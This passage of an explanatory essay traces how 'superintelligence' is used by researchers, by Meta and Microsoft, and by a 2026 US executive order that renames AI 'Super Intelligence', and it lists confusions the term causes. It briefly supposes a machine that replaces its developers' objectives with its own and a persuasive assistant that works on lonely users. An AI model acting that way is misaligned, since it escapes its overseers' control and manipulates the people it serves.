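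It is hard to tell how much the public has absorbed from such explainers, because surveys more often ask whether people fear or welcome advanced AI than what they think the terms mean. *Perceptions of Sentient AI and Other Digital Minds* (2025), by Anthis, Pauketat and colleagues, provides some indirect evidence from surveys of American adults in 2021 and 2023. The median respondent in 2023 expected AGI within two years and sentient AI within five. People who equated general intelligence with feeling would presumably have given the same date for both. The answers fit the idea that feeling is a later stage, as IBM's ladder implies, but they also fit the view that the two are unrelated and sentience is harder to build.

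In the same survey, 63% supported a ban on AI smarter than humans and 69% supported a ban on sentient AI. The figures might be similar because many people picture a single frightening machine with both properties, or equally because people dislike the two ideas for separate reasons.

### Superintelligence as a product

Companies mostly leave feelings out of the word. They have instead attached it to things they plan to sell.

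On 30 July 2025 Mark Zuckerberg, the head of Meta, published a letter called *Personal Superintelligence*. He wrote that superintelligence was "now in sight" and that Meta wanted to give everyone a personal one to help them pursue their goals, create things and be better friends. By contrast, he said, rivals wanted to direct superintelligence centrally at automating all valuable work.

Zuckerberg didn't define superintelligence in the letter, or specify whom such a system would have to outperform and by how much. If he used the term as Genewein and colleagues do, giving each user a superintelligence would be like giving them a company of tens of thousands of experts. An assistant that was very helpful but not superintelligent could do most of what he described.

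His clearest promise is that a personal superintelligence would know its user "deeply", and he expected people to use it through devices such as glasses that see what they see and hear what they hear. That information would help a system read emotion. If the glasses had recorded the customer's last washing machine flooding her kitchen, the assistant would not need to infer from her repeated question why she was worried about leaks. But this advantage would come from the recordings, and a fairly ordinary model that had them might understand her better than a superintelligence with no record of her.

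Glasses worn all day would also give a persuasive system longer access to a person than a salesperson has, since a customer can walk out of a shop. Meta earns most of its money from advertising, so whom the assistant serves matters at least as much as how intelligent it is. A user and an advertiser might want different things from an assistant that knows when the user is lonely.

Microsoft instead describes its goal as "humanist" superintelligence. In *Towards Humanist Superintelligence*, published on 6 November 2025, Mustafa Suleyman, who runs the company's AI division, announced a team to build advanced AI that would always serve people. He said this AI would tend to be "domain specific" and would operate within limits, without a high degree of autonomy.

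Suleyman's usage has a precedent, since Bostrom was willing to call a chess computer a domain-specific superintelligence. But it departs from the main definitions, which require superiority in virtually all domains. One of Suleyman's examples was "medical superintelligence". Microsoft had tested a diagnostic system on difficult published cases, and it diagnosed about 85% of them correctly, compared with about 20% for a group of practising doctors. The doctors had to work without colleagues, reference books or AI tools. This made the comparison a cleaner test of unaided diagnosis, but weaker evidence of how the system would compare with doctors in a hospital, who routinely consult each other.

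The word "humanist" describes a goal, which the research definitions leave out. If a system stopped serving people, it would no longer be a humanist superintelligence, but it would be just as capable. The name can't make a system keep serving people. Suleyman's proposed limits on breadth and autonomy are more useful, because engineers can build them and inspectors can check them.

Suleyman's view of feelings was also nearly the opposite of the one in IBM's 2023 explainer. In his August 2025 essay, *We Must Build AI for People; Not to Be a Person*, he argued that developers should avoid making AI that seems conscious, because people would come to believe it has feelings and campaign for its rights. On his account, a well-designed superintelligence would show fewer signs of an inner life than some companion apps do now.

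Other companies use the word for the hypothetical system itself. Ilya Sutskever, a former chief scientist of OpenAI, co-founded Safe Superintelligence in 2024 and said its only product would be a safe superintelligence. In *The Gentle Singularity* (2025), Altman called OpenAI "a superintelligence research company". Such statements describe an aim, but are easy to misread as descriptions of something already on sale, especially when the company also sells chatbots.

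### The United States renames AI

On 22 September 2026, President Donald Trump told the United Nations General Assembly that AI should have a new name. Walker (2026) reported in *Trump wants to rebrand AI as "super intelligence"* that official documents would refer to AI as "super intelligence". Trump argued that "artificial" made the technology sound fake, according to Stanciuc (2026) in *Trump orders US agencies to call AI ‘super intelligence’*.

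He also held a vote on his social network, Truth Social, between "super intelligence" and "superior intelligence". "Super intelligence" won 65% of more than 50,000 votes. Stanciuc notes that the order Trump later signed cites no other consultation. The vote is poor evidence that people wanted a change, since neither option kept the old name and only his followers were likely to see it.

A week after the speech, on 29 September, Trump had lunch at the White House with nearly two dozen technology leaders to discuss the risks of AI. He signed Executive Order 14434, *Inaugurating the Era of Super Intelligence*, hours later, according to Hindustan Times' *Donald Trump issues order ‘inaugurating era of Super Intelligence’* (2026).

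Some executives signed a separate accord that day, according to Compton (2026) in *Trump signs executive order rebranding AI as 'Super Intelligence'*. Stanciuc reports that Trump posted two pages online with his signature and those of six technology leaders, including Sundar Pichai of Google, Dario Amodei of Anthropic and Greg Brockman of OpenAI. The executives' signatures probably belong to the accord, because an executive order needs only the president's, so they aren't evidence that the executives endorsed the government's new definition.

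### What the order covers

Federal agencies must now write "Super Intelligence" and "SI" instead of "Artificial Intelligence" and "AI". The change applies to official letters, public statements, websites, reports and policy documents, according to the law firm Wiley Rein in *Executive Order Rebrands AI as “Super Intelligence”* (2026). Existing statutes, regulations, contracts and grants keep their wording unless amended, and agencies have to comply only as far as the law permits.

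Wiley Rein points out that the order's new term, SI, covers whatever the National Artificial Intelligence Initiative Act already defines as AI. That means any machine-based system that works towards objectives people have set and whose predictions, recommendations or decisions affect a real or virtual environment.

A spam filter fits this definition easily. People give it the objective of catching junk mail, it predicts whether each message is junk, and its decision changes what appears in the inbox. A program that uses a shop's sales records to predict who will buy a warranty would probably fit too. The definition doesn't require a system to outperform anyone, and it specifies none of the four things a definition of superintelligence has to specify (domains, comparison class, margin and time).

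The definition may also leave out some systems that researchers would count. It refers to objectives that humans define, but one of the research definitions adds that a superintelligence could potentially set its own goals. On a literal reading, a machine that had replaced its developers' objectives with its own might not count as "Super Intelligence", even if it were clearly superintelligent. A court would probably get round this by pointing to the objectives the developers originally gave the machine, but the definition was written for ordinary software and wasn't meant to handle this case.

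The table shows how four uses of the word apply to the same three systems. Zuckerberg's letter has too little detail for its own row.

| Use of the word | A spam filter | AlphaFold, the protein program | A system far ahead of experts in virtually every field that feels nothing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Research definitions | No | No | Yes |
| IBM's 2023 explainer | No | No | No, because it has no emotions |
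| Microsoft's "humanist superintelligence" | No | Arguably | Only if it serves people and stays within limits |
| Executive Order 14434 | Yes | Yes | Yes, if people set its objectives |

### Changed pages and an overdue definition

Some agencies acted quickly. The day after the order, the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), which develops voluntary technical standards for AI, changed the web page it has had on the subject since 2017. *Super intelligence* (2017) now describes NIST's "super intelligence efforts" in research, testing and guidelines. The links on the page still use the old wording, including one to the AI Risk Management Framework, a guide that many companies use. NIST also includes "Super intelligence" in its list of topics.

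NASA published an introduction to artificial intelligence in May 2024. By 6 November 2026 it had become Friesen's *What is Super Intelligence?*, with a note that NASA was updating its communications because of the order. A student who searches for that question may now find NASA's account of ordinary software next to explanations of a hypothetical machine that surpasses humanity, with nothing in the title to distinguish them.

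The change is incomplete even at the White House. The menu above its *Fact Sheet* (2026) on the renaming still included a link labelled "Lead the World in AI".

The new term also appears in the name of a government body. In October Trump announced a "Super Intelligence Force" led by Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence, with members including Vice President JD Vance and Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent (Carter, 2026, *Trump announces 'Super Intelligence Force' led by DNI Jay Clayton*). "Intelligence" means information about foreign threats in Clayton's title, but AI in the name of the body. Someone who knew only the research meaning of "superintelligence" might think the government had set up a task force on machines that surpass people.

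The order gave Michael Kratsios, the president's science adviser, 60 days to propose a legal definition of SI for Congress and to consider whether it should replace the existing definition of AI. The deadline was 28 November. No proposal was publicly known by 5 December, although Kratsios could have submitted one without publishing it.

Wiley Rein expects the proposal to reflect the points Kratsios made to the UN Security Council on 23 September, when he emphasised economic growth and scientific discovery and argued against new international bodies that might hold innovation back. Those points concern how governments should treat the technology and give little indication of how he would define it. If he kept the present definition, Congress would have to decide whether to write into law a use of the term that contradicts its established meaning. If he moved closer to the research definitions,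 most of the software that agencies now call SI would need another name, and "artificial intelligence" would be the obvious choice.

### Was the old name so bad?

In its fact sheet, the White House also argued that the old name implies the tools merely copy human thinking. This argument has some merit. John McCarthy and three colleagues introduced the term in a 1955 proposal for a summer workshop at Dartmouth College, in which they conjectured that people could describe every feature of intelligence precisely enough for a machine to "simulate" it. A program does more than simulate a mathematician when it finds a proof no human had found.

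Long before Trump complained that "artificial" sounds fake, the economist and AI pioneer Herbert Simon discussed the word's unflattering associations in *The Sciences of the Artificial* (1969). The word can mean made by people, like artificial light, which really does illuminate a room, or imitation, like artificial flowers, which don't grow. The name doesn't specify which of the two a thinking machine resembles, and people have long disagreed about it.

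But these reasons only justify dropping "artificial", and they don't explain why "super" should be added. "Machine intelligence" would have removed the suggestion of fakery without implying anything about how capable the machine is. "Super" implies that the machine is highly capable, even though the term covers spam filters as well as Claude.

Croxton's *'Super Intelligence'* (2026) pointed out the day after Trump's speech that the new name was "an existing term of art". Tech Times UK's *Trump's 'Super Intelligence' Rebrand Creates A Bigger AI Problem* (2026) made the same criticism, because people already used the term for hypothetical machines that exceed human abilities across a broad range of tasks.

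The government writes the term as two words and researchers usually write it as one, but this does little to prevent confusion, because nobody can hear the difference in a speech and writers already mix the two spellings. *AI by any other name?*, Dickey's analysis for a professional association of privacy specialists, gives the government's new term as "super intelligence" in the headline and "superintelligence" in the summary. The abbreviation is also ambiguous, because SI also stands for the International System of Units, and NIST publishes the American guide to that system.

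Dickey describes a terminology challenge for organisations that have to show they manage AI responsibly, even though the legal definitions haven't changed yet. Wiley Rein warns that federal usage may diverge from state laws, international standards and companies' own compliance rules. If a firm sold the same scheduling software to a federal agency and a state government, the federal contract might refer to it as "SI" and the state contract as "AI". The firm's lawyers would have to confirm that the two terms currently mean the same thing, and check again if Congress adopted a new definition.

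This is more a nuisance than a danger, and many people will keep saying "AI". The damage to public discussion could be more serious. According to Wiley Rein's summary of the Security Council speech, Kratsios opposed new international controls on SI, the administration's term for all AI. The draft treaty on superintelligence concerns a hypothetical system able to destroy humanity. A diplomat could oppose an international regulator for spam filters and still favour that treaty, but the new vocabulary makes the two positions sound inconsistent.

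### Five confusions and what they lead to

Because the word has so many uses, people can easily carry an assumption from one to another. The most common mistake is probably to treat a system that is superhuman at one task as a superintelligence. The phrase "medical superintelligence" makes this mistake easy. A system can outdo doctors at diagnosis and be no better than a tired intern at judging how much bad news a patient can take in at once, so a hospital that bought it for the diagnoses would have to test its bedside manner separately. The mistake can also make people complacent. Warnings about superintelligence concern systems that are far ahead of humans in virtually every domain, including the ones a person would need to keep such a system under control. Those warnings sound silly to someone who thinks superintelligence arrived with Deep Blue in 1997 and did no harm.

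People also confuse reading emotion with feeling it. Some users then trust a companion app because it seems to care, while sceptics certain that software feels nothing may see no need for rules on emotional manipulation until machines become conscious. But an AI sales agent can notice that a customer is frightened of leaks without being conscious.

The more demanding definitions of AGI already include reading emotion, and neither AGI nor ASI requires feelings, but IBM's ladder encourages the related belief that emotion separates the two. A regulator who adopted feelings as the test for superintelligence would have no accepted way to detect them in a machine. A developer could build a system that outperformed every research institute in the world and truthfully say that nobody had shown it to be superintelligent. The law would not apply to that system until philosophers agreed on how to tell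 whether something has feelings, which they have debated for centuries.

Kaplan and Haenlein's picture of instant solutions is one source of the idea that a superintelligence would know everything. Genewein and colleagues reject this idea because reasoning can't replace missing information. Believing it can make people fatalistic. If they think the machine will find out anyway, they may see no point in keeping promotion decisions confidential or requiring two people to approve a bank transfer, although these are among the easier ways to limit what a persuasive system can do. The belief can also make people too trusting. Someone may cancel dinner because she trusts her personal superintelligence's assessment that her friend is angry with her, when the friend is only short of sleep.

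The newest confusion is to read a ban on superintelligence as a ban on all AI. In a speech at the UN, Trump proposed using the term "superintelligence" for the whole technology. The next day, Sanders and Casar announced a bill that proposed prison sentences for building superintelligence. Roll Call's *AI ‘superintelligence’ ban proposed by Casar, Sanders* (2026) described the bill as drawing a line at "one type of AI".

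The bill has its own definitions, so the executive order doesn't extend it to spam filters. An opponent who says that the bill would outlaw "SI", in the government's sense, wrongly implies that voters would lose their spam filters and satnavs. Critics would have a stronger case if they objected to the bill's threshold, since it could make illegal a system that only matched people across a broad range of tasks, which "superintelligence" doesn't usually cover.

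Many voters would have trouble spotting the error. When the Pew Research Center asked Americans in December 2022 to identify everyday uses of AI, only 30% got all six questions right, and only about half recognised that an email service uses AI to filter spam. A poll question about banning "super intelligence" now combines the views of people who imagine a machine beyond human control with those of people who imagine the chatbot on their phone, so the result can't be compared with polls taken before September 2026. Pollsters can avoid this by describing the system instead of naming it, as Anthis and colleagues did when they asked about AI smarter than humans. Legislators can likewise state in a bill which abilities they mean and whom a system has to outperform.
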